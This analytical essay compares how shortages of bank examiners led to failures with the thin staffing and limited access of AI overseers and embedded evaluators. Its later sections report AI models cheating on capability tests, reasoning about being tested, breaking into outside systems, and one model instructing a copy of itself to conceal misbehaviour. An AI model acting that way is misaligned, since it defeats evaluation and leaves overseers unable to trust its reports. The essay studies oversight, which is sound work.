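Delayed publication has a precedent in computer security, where researchers often give a company about 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish it. A report that comes out a year late can still show whether an examiner was too lenient, but it is of little use to customers, who may have moved on to a newer model by then, and of no use to a minister who had to decide about the release. Customers and ministers need at least a short summary at the time.

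The tiers also let whoever writes the summary leave out embarrassing findings by calling them dangerous, so someone else has to compare the summary with the full record. An inspector general could do this, or a few experts with security clearance who report to the legislature. They would certify that the public version is fair and that each omission has a real reason, without needing to repeat the tests. They would have to come from outside both the developers and the overseer, and few people may qualify.

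## What breaks when bank supervisors lose examiners?

An overseer with secure independence, wide discretion and good outside checks can still fail if it has too few people who can examine a firm. The effect of losing examiners is hard to measure because agencies usually send more of them to banks already in trouble, so a simple comparison of banks might make it look as if examiners cause failures. The best evidence therefore comes from an American office that lost nearly all its supervisors because it moved to another city.

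### From Little Rock to Dallas

In the early 1980s, twelve regional Federal Home Loan Banks shared oversight of America's thrifts with the Bank Board in Washington. The Board's examiners mostly checked a thrift's accounts against the rules and had no authority to judge what its loans were worth. The regional banks' supervisors visited thrifts, judged their loans and managers, and pressed directors to fix problems.

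The ninth district covered Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi, New Mexico and Texas. In September 1983 its regional bank moved from Little Rock to Dallas, only months after the Board approved the move. The relocation packages were meagre, and 37 of the 48 people in the supervision division resigned, including its chief. Most of the other eleven were clerks or junior assistants. The two remaining field supervisors divided almost 500 thrifts between them. Later in the crisis, a supervisor normally handled at most three.

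*The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2021) treated the move as a natural experiment. An earlier version, *The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking* (2018), calculated that examinations per thrift fell by 28%. The loss of supervision was greater than that, because most of the remaining examinations took less than a day instead of several days. Rebuilding took over two years, partly because the White House budget office ordered staff reductions at the end of 1983. Edwin Gray, the Board's chairman, told The Texas Observer (1989) that the budget director had answered none of his letters while he was asking for more examinations.

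Kandrac and Schlusche compared about 170 federally chartered thrifts in the ninth district with those elsewhere, before and after the move. All of them had the same capital requirements and limits on what they could buy, so different rules can't explain the results. Congress had recently let thrifts make riskier property investments, such as loans to developers. Before the move, the share of assets in these investments moved in parallel in the two groups. Afterwards it rose sharply in the ninth district and hardly changed elsewhere.

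The extra increase averaged roughly 3.5 to 5 percentage points of assets and exceeded 7 points by the end of 1985. The thrifts' capital averaged only about 3.5% of assets. A thrift with $100 million of assets would have had $3.5 million of capital and an extra $7 million in risky property, so losing half of the extra investment would have wiped out its capital.

Ninth-district thrifts also grew 15–21% more than the others. Their reported capital ratios improved slightly, but only because they relied more on accounting items such as goodwill and deferred losses. Without these items, their capital fell by about one percentage point of assets relative to other thrifts.

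In early 1986 the Board borrowed 250 supervisors and examiners from the other districts for six weeks. They knew nothing about these thrifts, but the extra risk stopped growing when they arrived. Enforcement actions rose 76% from the previous year, and staff sent more than 500 criminal referrals to the Justice Department.

Many of the thrifts failed anyway. Kandrac and Schlusche attribute about 24 extra failures to the loss of supervision, at a cost of $5.4 billion to the insurance fund. This is their least certain result because they inferred those failures indirectly. They estimated how much risky investments raised the chance of failure in other districts, applied that to the extra risk in the ninth to get the number of failures, and multiplied that number by the average cost of a failure there. They have more direct evidence that regulators closed thrifts late. A year before failing,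 thrifts in the ninth district were about three times as likely as failed thrifts elsewhere to be below the minimum capital requirement.

### Was the move unrelated to the thrifts' condition?

Kandrac and Schlusche argue that the move happened because of politics and airports. Texans had wanted the regional bank since the 1950s, arguing that Dallas was the region's financial centre. Arkansas's members of Congress blocked the move until their influence declined after Senator John McClellan died in 1977. The comparison would be misleading if risky thrifts had arranged the move to escape their supervisors, but a GAO survey found that the district's thrifts had no clear preference for or against moving.

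But the loss of staff was less surprising than Kandrac and Schlusche suggest. In *Anticipated Benefits of Moving Federal Home Loan Bank of Little Rock* (1981), the GAO had considered how many employees would move and how losing the rest would affect the bank, and it recommended rejecting the plan. Thrifts could therefore have guessed that supervision would weaken. Even a predictable loss makes a good experiment if the thrifts' condition didn't cause it, and the thrifts probably didn't act on the prediction, because their risky investments didn't start rising faster before September 1983.

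Falling oil prices are a more serious worry, because Texas and Louisiana depended on oil. Kandrac and Schlusche compared Arkansas with neighbouring Missouri, which also produced little oil but belonged to another district. Arkansas thrifts still took on more risk. Leaving out Texas made almost no difference to the results. The most persuasive test used commercial banks in the same places that were similar to the thrifts in size and business but had different supervisors. These banks did not increase their risky property lending after the move.

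All the affected thrifts belonged to one district, so another event that affected only thrifts in those five states could still explain part of the result. A second experiment makes that less likely. *Hub-and-Spoke Regulation and Bank Leverage* (Gopalan, Kalda and Manela, 2021) studied banks whose regulator had closed its local field offices. These banks paid out more cash, took on more debt relative to capital and lent more than similar banks in the same area.

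### What extra hours buy

Few agencies lose three quarters of a division at once, so for most budgets it matters more what a few more or fewer hours of supervision are worth. Eisenbach, Lucca and Townsend (2021), in *Resource Allocation in Bank Supervision*, used records of the hours Federal Reserve staff spent on each bank holding company. To separate the effect of supervision from the effect of risk, they looked partly at the condition of other banks in the same district. When those banks are in trouble, a bank gets fewer hours for reasons unrelated to its own condition.

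They estimated that doubling the hours spent on a bank lowers its chance of severe stress (failure or a rating of 4 or 5) in the following year by 2.3 percentage points, from an average of 5.3% to about 3%. For banks that already had such a rating, the reduction was 8 percentage points. Supervisors already spend more than three times as many hours on these banks as on those rated 1, but by this estimate, shifting even more time to them would reduce the number of troubled banks.

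Supervisors with too few hours must also choose between large and small banks. The Fed increased its supervisory staff by about half after the 2007–09 crisis and moved much of its attention to the largest banks. Adjusted for size and risk, hours rose by about 90% at banks with more than $10 billion in assets and fell by about 20% at smaller ones. Risk rose at the small banks by more than it fell at the large ones. The shift may still have been the right choice, because a large bank's failure does more damage to others.

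Eisenbach and colleagues also calculated that bank distress during the crisis and its immediate aftermath would have been about 10% lower if the Fed had already had its 2014 staff in 2007. The larger staff would have helped noticeably but not come close to preventing the crisis.

The largest banks in each Fed district get extra attention from supervisors, so a bank near the top of its district's ranking gets more than a bank of the same size that ranks much lower in another district. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2020) compares such banks. The top-ranked banks had steadier earnings and a 15–25% lower share of bad loans, and they were no less profitable and did not grow significantly more slowly. Correia and colleagues found that strict examiners reduced lending, so more attention may do less economic harm than more severity. But a region's most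 prominent bank may also be cautious for reasons unrelated to its supervisors.

Eisenbach and colleagues roughly estimate that a 1% increase in the supervisory budgets of the three federal agencies would cost $47 million and save about $270 million in expected bankruptcy costs. They apply the drop in the average bank's chance of failure to the assets of all banks, even though a few giant banks hold a large part of those assets and may respond differently. Kandrac, Schlusche, Hirtle, Kovner, Plosser, Eisenbach and Lucca all worked for the Federal Reserve when they wrote these papers. Their employer benefits from evidence that supervision is worth paying for, though that doesn't make them wrong.

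### Signature Bank

Signature Bank of New York grew from $43 billion in assets in 2017 to $118 billion in 2021, mostly by attracting uninsured deposits. It failed on 12 March 2023, two days after Silicon Valley Bank, and cost the deposit insurance fund an estimated $2.4 billion.

The FDIC (2023) acknowledged in its own review that it had not managed to staff Signature Bank's examination team adequately since 2017. Its New York office had 61 posts for examiners of large banks, according to The Star's *Signature Bank oversight hampered by lack of staff* (2023). From 2020 onwards, an average of 40% were empty or held by temporary staff. New York is expensive, and other regulators and private firms paid more.

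The FDIC team examining Signature Bank had three authorised posts in 2017 and seven in 2022. At least one post was vacant 60% of the time, and 17 different people worked on the team in about six years. When the lead examiner's term ended in 2021, the FDIC advertised the job twice without finding a qualified applicant. A manager then covered the role alongside his existing job for much of 2022.

The FDIC planned 49 targeted reviews at Signature for 2017–2021 but cancelled or postponed 14 of them, generally for lack of staff. Two of the 14 would have covered the models the bank used to measure risk. Of the 36 reviews that led to a formal letter, 17 took at least 250 days from start to letter.

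The delays mattered most in the bank's last year. In March 2022 examiners reviewed how Signature was run and found serious weaknesses, which they described to its managers in May. The New York office held back its letter about them until January 2023 because it had not finished its annual report on 2021. That report went out in December 2022, 347 days after the end of the year it covered, and called the board's and managers' oversight satisfactory. Signature's reply to the letter was due on 9 March, but the bank asked for more time and failed three days later.

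A shortage of examiners doesn't explain all of this. The office's managers chose to send the documents in strict order, and total examination hours were close to plan or above it in every year except 2018. But temporary staff filled some of the gaps, and according to the review, as quoted in bankregblog's *SBNY's Data Issues*, FDIC officials said it takes at least six months to get to know a bank of this size. An agency can therefore make up lost hours with examiners who don't yet know the bank.

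### HIH Insurance

HIH was Australia's second-largest insurer when it collapsed in 2001, with debts that Insurance Times put at A$5.3 billion. Its supervisor, the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA), was less than three years old. The government had created APRA by merging the supervisory work of 11 agencies, and expected the merger to save money.

The old agencies had employed about 550 people in supervision and related office work. Super Review (2005) reported that APRA had fewer than 400 by the time HIH collapsed, and that its chairman, John Laker, said it had lost experienced supervisors and specialists as well as administrators. APRA had also put its head office in Sydney, while many of its insurance supervisors had worked in Canberra, and as in the move to Dallas, this made them harder to keep. Nearly all of the previous insurance regulator's experts on general insurance,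 HIH's business, lost their jobs in the changeover, according to Insurance News' *Palmer report outlines APRA's role in HIH's demise*.

A royal commission into the collapse heard that APRA had meant to assign seven officers to HIH but had only three, and then one or two by late 2000. New staff got a one-page summary of each company and about six days of training. These details come from the World Socialist Web Site (2003), a partisan outlet, but they fit the findings of John Palmer, a former Canadian regulator who reviewed APRA's work. According to Super Review (2004), Palmer found that APRA's methods didn't help front-line staff spot early warnings or know when to involve senior managers.

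The commission's senior counsel accused APRA of missing at least 17 opportunities in the two years before the collapse. But according to ANZSOG (2005), a school of government, the commission concluded that APRA could not have prevented the failure, although APRA had underestimated the problem and responded too slowly. HIH's collapse is therefore better evidence that losing experts slows a supervisor down than that it causes firms to fail.

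### How lost capacity turns into failure

An agency that loses examiners has to cancel or shorten examinations, so its information about a firm gets older and it relies more on the firm's own reports. Replacement staff don't know the firm well enough to recognise what is unusual, so they spend more time checking whether a policy exists or a form is complete. They are also less likely to challenge managers who know far more than they do, and by the time the agency acts, the losses have grown.

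The evidence for some of these steps is much better than for others.

| Step | Best evidence | Measured or inferred? |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer examinations | 28% drop in the ninth district; 14 of 49 reviews cancelled or postponed at Signature | Measured |
| Older information | Signature's annual reports, each later than the median for such banks | Measured, at one bank |
| Reliance on the firm's reports | Ninth-district thrifts flattered their capital | The flattery is measured; supervisors' reliance is inferred |
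| Checklists in place of judgement | Six days of training at APRA | Inferred |
| Reluctance to challenge | Signature's managers kept a satisfactory rating | Inferred |
| Late action | Ninth-district thrifts stayed open longer while short of capital | Measured |

Supervisors rely on checklists for other reasons too. In an essay for the Systemic Risk Centre (2025), Michael Hsu, the former acting head of the OCC, blames supervisors' fear of making mistakes. Tarullo blames agencies' efforts to keep track of their own staff. Either could happen at a fully staffed agency. A shortage of examiners probably makes checklists more tempting because they are quicker than an investigation, but nobody seems to have tested this.

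Firms also behave differently when fewer people are watching them. The sequence leaves out this effect, though it has the strongest evidence. Ninth-district thrifts moved into riskier property soon after the supervisors left, well before a late report or a missed warning could have made much difference.

### Didn't Silicon Valley Bank have enough examiners?

Examiners had found many of the problems at Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) and Signature Bank before the banks failed. The FDIC Office of Inspector General's *Material Loss Review of Signature Bank of New York* (2023) counted 49 open recommendations and three more serious findings, and noted that examiners had raised concerns about the bank's liquidity since 2018. Yet the FDIC did not lower its rating of Signature's managers until the day before the bank failed. Correia and colleagues found that supervisors generally foresee bank failures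 with high accuracy. If supervisors already know which banks are in trouble, hiring more of them may only produce more warnings that banks ignore.

However, SVB's supervision may have been understaffed. The hours scheduled for it fell by more than 40% from 2017 to 2020 while the bank was growing, according to News Sniffer's *Key Takeaways From Regulatory Review of Bank Failures*, a news report on the Fed's review. More hours might have revealed the bank's problems a year or two earlier, when it had more time to fix them, but they would not have made supervisors act faster on what they already knew.

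The Fed and the FDIC also explained their failures differently. FindKnowDo's *FDIC Finds Poor Management and Lack of Oversight Causes of Signature Bank* points out that the FDIC emphasised a staff shortage and did not mention any change in supervisory culture, which the Fed had stressed in its review of SVB. Both explanations suited the people who gave them. In the FDIC's case, a staff shortage helps justify a bigger budget.

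The 1986 operation in Texas is the best evidence that sending more people can lead to action. But those 250 people also had the full support of the Board's chairman and no past decisions about these thrifts to defend. An agency that hired as many people but discouraged them from confronting banks would probably achieve much less. On this evidence, adding examiners helps most where an agency has very few or where its leaders want problems fixed.

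### The cuts of 2025 and 2026

On 30 October 2025 Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, told staff that her division would shrink to about 350 people by the end of 2026, from nearly 500 authorised positions. She hoped most of the cuts would come from retirements, ordinary departures and voluntary buyouts, according to a memo seen by Banking Dive. The Fed was already planning to cut its total workforce by about 10%, in line with President Trump's efforts to shrink the government (Reuters, *Fed's Bowman plans to cut bank supervision unit by about 30%*). Tarullo also cites a report of job cuts at the OCC.

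Bowman wanted a "flatter" organisation with fewer layers of management, which could speed up decisions. Faster decisions might have helped SVB's supervisors. In a speech the same day, she said the regulatory system had become too complicated and imposed "unnecessary and significant costs" on banks and their customers, according to PYMNTS's *Federal Reserve to Cut Staff and Management Layers at Supervision Division*. Senator Elizabeth Warren replied that the Fed was repeating its mistakes from before the 2008 crisis. Former regulators interviewed for Central Banking's *Bowman's Fed may limp on by after staff cuts* warned that the cuts could make the division less efficient.

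The 30% figure applies to the Fed Board's division in Washington, while the twelve regional Reserve Banks have their own supervisory staff. It is also measured from the number of authorised posts, some of which may have been vacant. Estimates of the effect of an hour of examination therefore can't show directly what this cut will do.

How the Fed cuts staff may matter as much as how many people it cuts. When an agency pays volunteers to leave, it doesn't choose whom it loses, and the people with the best prospects elsewhere are often the most skilled. The staff who left Little Rock also went by choice. Under the new American standards, each supervisory finding may also take more work.

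Technology might make up for some of the losses, though neither Hsu nor Tarullo describes a system that could already replace 150 people. Hsu says a full examination can occupy up to a dozen people for six to twelve weeks, and would automate routine checks so that examiners can focus on the biggest risks. Tarullo expects supervision to fail under leaders who cut it sharply, but also thinks AI may eventually be the best way to improve it.

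There is no good evidence yet of how the cuts have affected banks. In the ninth district, the extra risk built up over two years, and many of the failures came later. Cancelled reviews and late letters would be earlier signs, but supervisors normally keep these confidential. The public did not learn until after Signature failed that its examiners had cancelled or postponed 14 reviews.

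## Do AI overseers have the examiners they need?

AI overseers have always had fewer examiners than the Fed. The Associated Press report on ABC News calls the US centre "tiny" and says its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of that of Britain's AI Security Institute, which implies roughly $80 million for the British body. The US centre has the smaller budget even though most frontier developers are American.

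Thomas estimates that a good AI engineer costs $1 million a year. At that rate, the US centre's whole budget would pay for ten and leave nothing for computing. The centre can hire more than ten people only because it pays them much less. Federal rules limit most civil servants to about $200,000 a year. The British institute's job advertisements in 2025 offered up to about £145,000. Some good researchers will accept these salaries because they care about the work, but they can leave at any time for jobs that pay several times as much.

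The European Commission said in 2025 that its AI Office had more than 125 staff. Many of them funded research, promoted the use of AI or worked on rules for other kinds of AI system, so the number examining frontier models was much smaller.

Large banks get far more attention. Giving five frontier developers dedicated teams like those that examine the largest banks would take about 100 examiners and cost $100 million a year at Thomas's estimate. That is ten times the US centre's budget but close to what Representative Obernolte thought the centre needed.

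The US centre has also lost directors and other senior officials. A unit this small can lose much of its knowledge when a few people leave. The thrift supervisors lost knowledge in the same way, on a larger scale, when their office moved to Dallas.

Private evaluators have much more money than the US centre. METR raised around $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, about seven times the centre's annual budget. In September, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. If they do, together they will spend about 40 times as much per year as the centre.

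### What an AI examiner does

An AI examiner's work includes at least five tasks, which need different skills and different kinds of access.

| Task | Main skills | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Run tests | Machine learning, statistics | The model and enough computing power |
| Draw out hidden abilities | Prompting, building tools, further training | Versions without safeguards; the model's written reasoning |
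| Read logs | Data analysis, computer security | Records of training, tests and use inside the company |
| Judge a safety argument | Research experience, scepticism | The company's full evidence, including what it leaves out of public reports |
| Inspect models used only inside the company | Security, interviewing, auditing | Unreleased models, monitoring systems and staff |

Even running a test takes a good deal of judgement. In June 2026 METR (2026) tried to measure the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in hours of a skilled person's work, at which it succeeds half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same way. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR treated the cheating.

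| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Too long for the tests to measure reliably |

METR didn't trust any of these numbers. It still concluded, based on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI had supplied, that the model's abilities were not far beyond its competitors'. A less experienced examiner might have reported only the 11.3 hours from METR's standard calculation.

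METR also looked for hidden abilities by using a version of the model that OpenAI called "railfree" and by reading the model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. The model often seemed to reason about the test itself. A model that can tell it is being tested may behave better than usual or do worse on purpose, and an examiner who sees only its answers may not notice.

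Logs are hard to check because there are so many of them. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents in which its Claude models had broken into other organisations' systems during cyber security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the search missed some relevant transcripts, which contained a fourth incident. Staff found these transcripts in August while gathering files METR had requested, before METR had examined anything.

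Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the search flagged. At one minute per transcript, that review would have taken about 85 people a year. AI overseers need software to read logs on this scale.

Judging a safety argument is similar to reviewing a scientific paper. The section on misalignment in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rests on eight numbered claims, including that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly and that the company has thought of enough ways things could go wrong. An examiner has to check the evidence for each claim and whether the conclusion would still hold if one of them failed.

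In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February report on the risks of AI that automates AI research and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used its model. A reviewer working from a checklist would have recorded only that Anthropic had done a survey, but METR objected to the survey's sample size and to the framing and coarseness of its questions.

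Models used only inside a company are the hardest to examine from outside. Apollo Research, a private evaluator that studies whether models deceive their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of a finished model could not have caught the attack on Hugging Face. Apollo also points out that many risks depend on a company's procedures as much as on the model. For example, an examiner needs to know whether the company monitors every copy of a model and how staff respond to alarms.

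### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

A government that can't hire enough examiners could rely on private evaluators, but developers largely set the terms on which those evaluators work. Two agreements from autumn 2026 show how much these terms can differ.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started receiving "employee-like" access. Sizov (2026), writing for the Ukrainian site InternetUA, reports that six METR staff have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues, and compares the arrangement to the resident examiners that regulators place in the largest banks. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can remove information in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer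 data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

Altman had promised employee-level access at OpenAI in September. The agreements that OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced on 16 November are more limited:

- Apollo Research has six people inside OpenAI for four months. They are investigating whether models try to undermine attempts to control them, and whether OpenAI would notice, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).
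- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. It can set its own priorities within that run.
- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has six weeks to review OpenAI's tests for deception and similar behaviour.
- Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will mainly help OpenAI's own researchers find problems during training.

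Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not comparable to an employee's, and NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the programme much more restrictive than Altman had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined, but an evaluator that might sell itself to the company it examines has a conflict of interest.

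The table compares two of these arrangements with bank examination.

| | Bank examiner | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | A legal right to the bank's information | Similar to Anthropic's own risk assessors | Selected models and records; OpenAI decides on requests for more |
| Choice of staff | The agency | METR supplies the team | OpenAI must approve each person |
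| Redaction | The bank can't edit the examiner's report | Narrow categories agreed in advance | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Publication | Mostly forbidden | Anthropic has no veto | OpenAI sees the report first; nothing on internal-only models |
| Ending the arrangement | The bank can't send examiners away | No law obliges Anthropic to continue | Ends after six weeks, with a fuller assessment planned for 2027 |
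| Power over the firm | Ratings, formal orders, fines | None | None |

The most important difference between bank examiners and private AI evaluators is that the examiners' agency can act on what they find, even though they publish very little. Private evaluators have no such backing. Their influence comes mainly from what they publish, so a redaction weakens them much more than it would weaken a bank examiner.

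Delays in publishing findings can also weaken outside examiners. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that the principles OpenAI set out for outside assessors in September included time to fix problems before publication. Such a delay is sensible for a security flaw that attackers could use, but much less so for evidence that a model deceives its users, if publication waits until after the model's release.

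A less obvious limit in Apollo's agreement, according to the Apollo announcement Mowshowitz quotes, is that Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. The limit protects OpenAI from office gossip, but it may also keep the kind of soft information that bank examiners rely on out of the reports.

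### What METR found and what it could publish

METR published three reviews of Anthropic in October and November 2026, which give some idea of how much access is worth.

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal report, without the new access. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models low, but they thought the risk was low mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because the safeguards were good. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it, but it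 did neither.

For the November reviews, Anthropic gave METR extensive non-public data on how much AI was speeding up its research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of this speed-up probably came from AI's help with the research. The companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (METR, 2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

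This result is useful because a threshold only works if somebody notices when a model crosses it, and METR was able to question the company's judgement about whether one had. An outsider with only the public report would have had a much weaker basis for doing so.

But readers can't check METR's reasoning. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions but redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers move faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. That is better than hiding the redactions, but a sceptic who doubts that progress has doubled still can't redo the calculation. METR itself was quite uncertain, because much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

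Anthropic's reason may well be genuine, since a description of how AI speeds up research could help a rival speed up its own. But the most commercially valuable evidence here also matters most for safety. If deeper access generally produces findings that evaluators can't publish, the public will gain less from it than the evaluators do. A law could partly solve this by giving a government overseer the unredacted version. Transluce's full findings will go to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which is independent of OpenAI's managers but not of OpenAI.

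The other worry is that readers have to trust METR. Before the October agreement, Gyges (2026) wrote in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR was too small, too close to Anthropic and dependent on permission Anthropic could revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some AI company employees. Rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify people with such ties.

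METR has since repeatedly criticised Anthropic's reports, which counts against the charge that it simply approves what the company does. But it has also agreed with the central conclusion of each autumn review, that the risk was low. Nobody knows what would happen to its access if it concluded that Anthropic should stop training a model. METR also warned readers not to treat its June test of GPT-5.6 as "robust formal oversight". OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that relied on non-public information, though it didn't use that right to change any conclusion.

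### Paying for examiners and training them

Money is probably not the main obstacle to hiring more examiners. A yearly budget of $100 million, split among five developers, would cost each $20 million, a tenth of what Anthropic alone expects to invest in evaluation. The difficulty is that developers who choose and pay their own evaluators can replace strict ones. A compulsory fee, paid to an overseer that assigns the examiners, would prevent this. Nguyen and colleagues would also tie developers to multi-year agreements covering both money and access, so that a company couldn't quietly withdraw either.

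Special pay scales would help, but not every examiner needs one. People who interview staff, check incident records or audit security procedures don't have to be leading AI researchers. A team of 20 with five engineers paid $1 million each and 15 other examiners paid $200,000 each would cost $8 million a year, compared with $20 million if everyone earned $1 million. Five such teams would cost $40 million, about half the British institute's implied budget. Congress would still have to accept paying 25 public employees far more than the president.

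Secondments are a quicker source of expertise. Thomas suggests that developers lend engineers to the committees that draft technical rules, and Nguyen and colleagues suggest that these engineers help build shared testing tools. This seems safe enough where several companies can see the result. Lending engineers to examine particular companies would be much riskier, because each engineer would be inspecting either a competitor or a future employer.

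Licensing could make examiners less dependent on any one employer. Under Thomas's plan, a company's safety officers might need a licence from the self-regulatory organisation before they could sign off on important tests. Officers could lose their licence for approving a misleading test, and if they refused to approve it, they could take their licence to another company. Nguyen and colleagues want stable careers for outside evaluators too, along with scholarships that students repay by working in the public interest. These ideas would take years to produce experienced people, and an exam on this year's methods might be out of date before many candidates had passed it.

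Evaluators also need security staff, because they hold secrets from several developers. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key for accessing public AI models and later probed its systems. METR believes the attackers got nothing sensitive.

### Could AI do some of the examining?

Tarullo doubts that modest reforms can fix bank supervision's problems with expertise and incentives, or managers' inability to see what their examiners do. He thinks AI "may ultimately be the best bet". Banks increasingly use AI to manage their own risks, so supervisors may eventually need it just to keep up.

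The case for using AI tools is even stronger in overseeing AI developers, because there are so many transcripts to review. An AI tool could read all of them, compare a safety report with the underlying data, and repeat a company's tests overnight. A small team could then spend its time on the cases that need judgement.

The best tools, though, come from the companies under examination. Anthropic used Claude to review transcripts of Claude, and its August risk report includes Claude's review of the section on misalignment. The incidents OpenAI reported to METR include attempts by GPT-5.6 Sol to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. An examiner who used GPT-5.6 Sol to read its own logs might be relying on a copy that had received such instructions. Even an honest model could have the same blind spots as the one it was checking.

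Developers can also change or withdraw their models. An examiner who depended on Fable 5 would have lost it for almost three weeks in June. Using models from several developers would reduce this risk. Models with downloadable weights would reduce it further, because an overseer could run them on its own computers. It could also do so without revealing what it was looking for. However, these models tend to be less capable than the best closed models.

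Examiners would also have to check the tool's work, which is hard to do by sampling. If they read a random sample of 3,000 transcripts that the tool had cleared and found no incidents, they could be about 95% confident that fewer than one in 1,000 of the cleared transcripts contained an incident. Among 9 million transcripts, that could still mean up to 9,000 incidents.

Planting fake incidents is a better test. If examiners hid 200 in the logs and the tool found 190, they would know it missed about 5% of incidents like those. They would learn little about kinds of misbehaviour they hadn't thought to fake, so the overseer would still need people with enough experience to imagine what a model might do.
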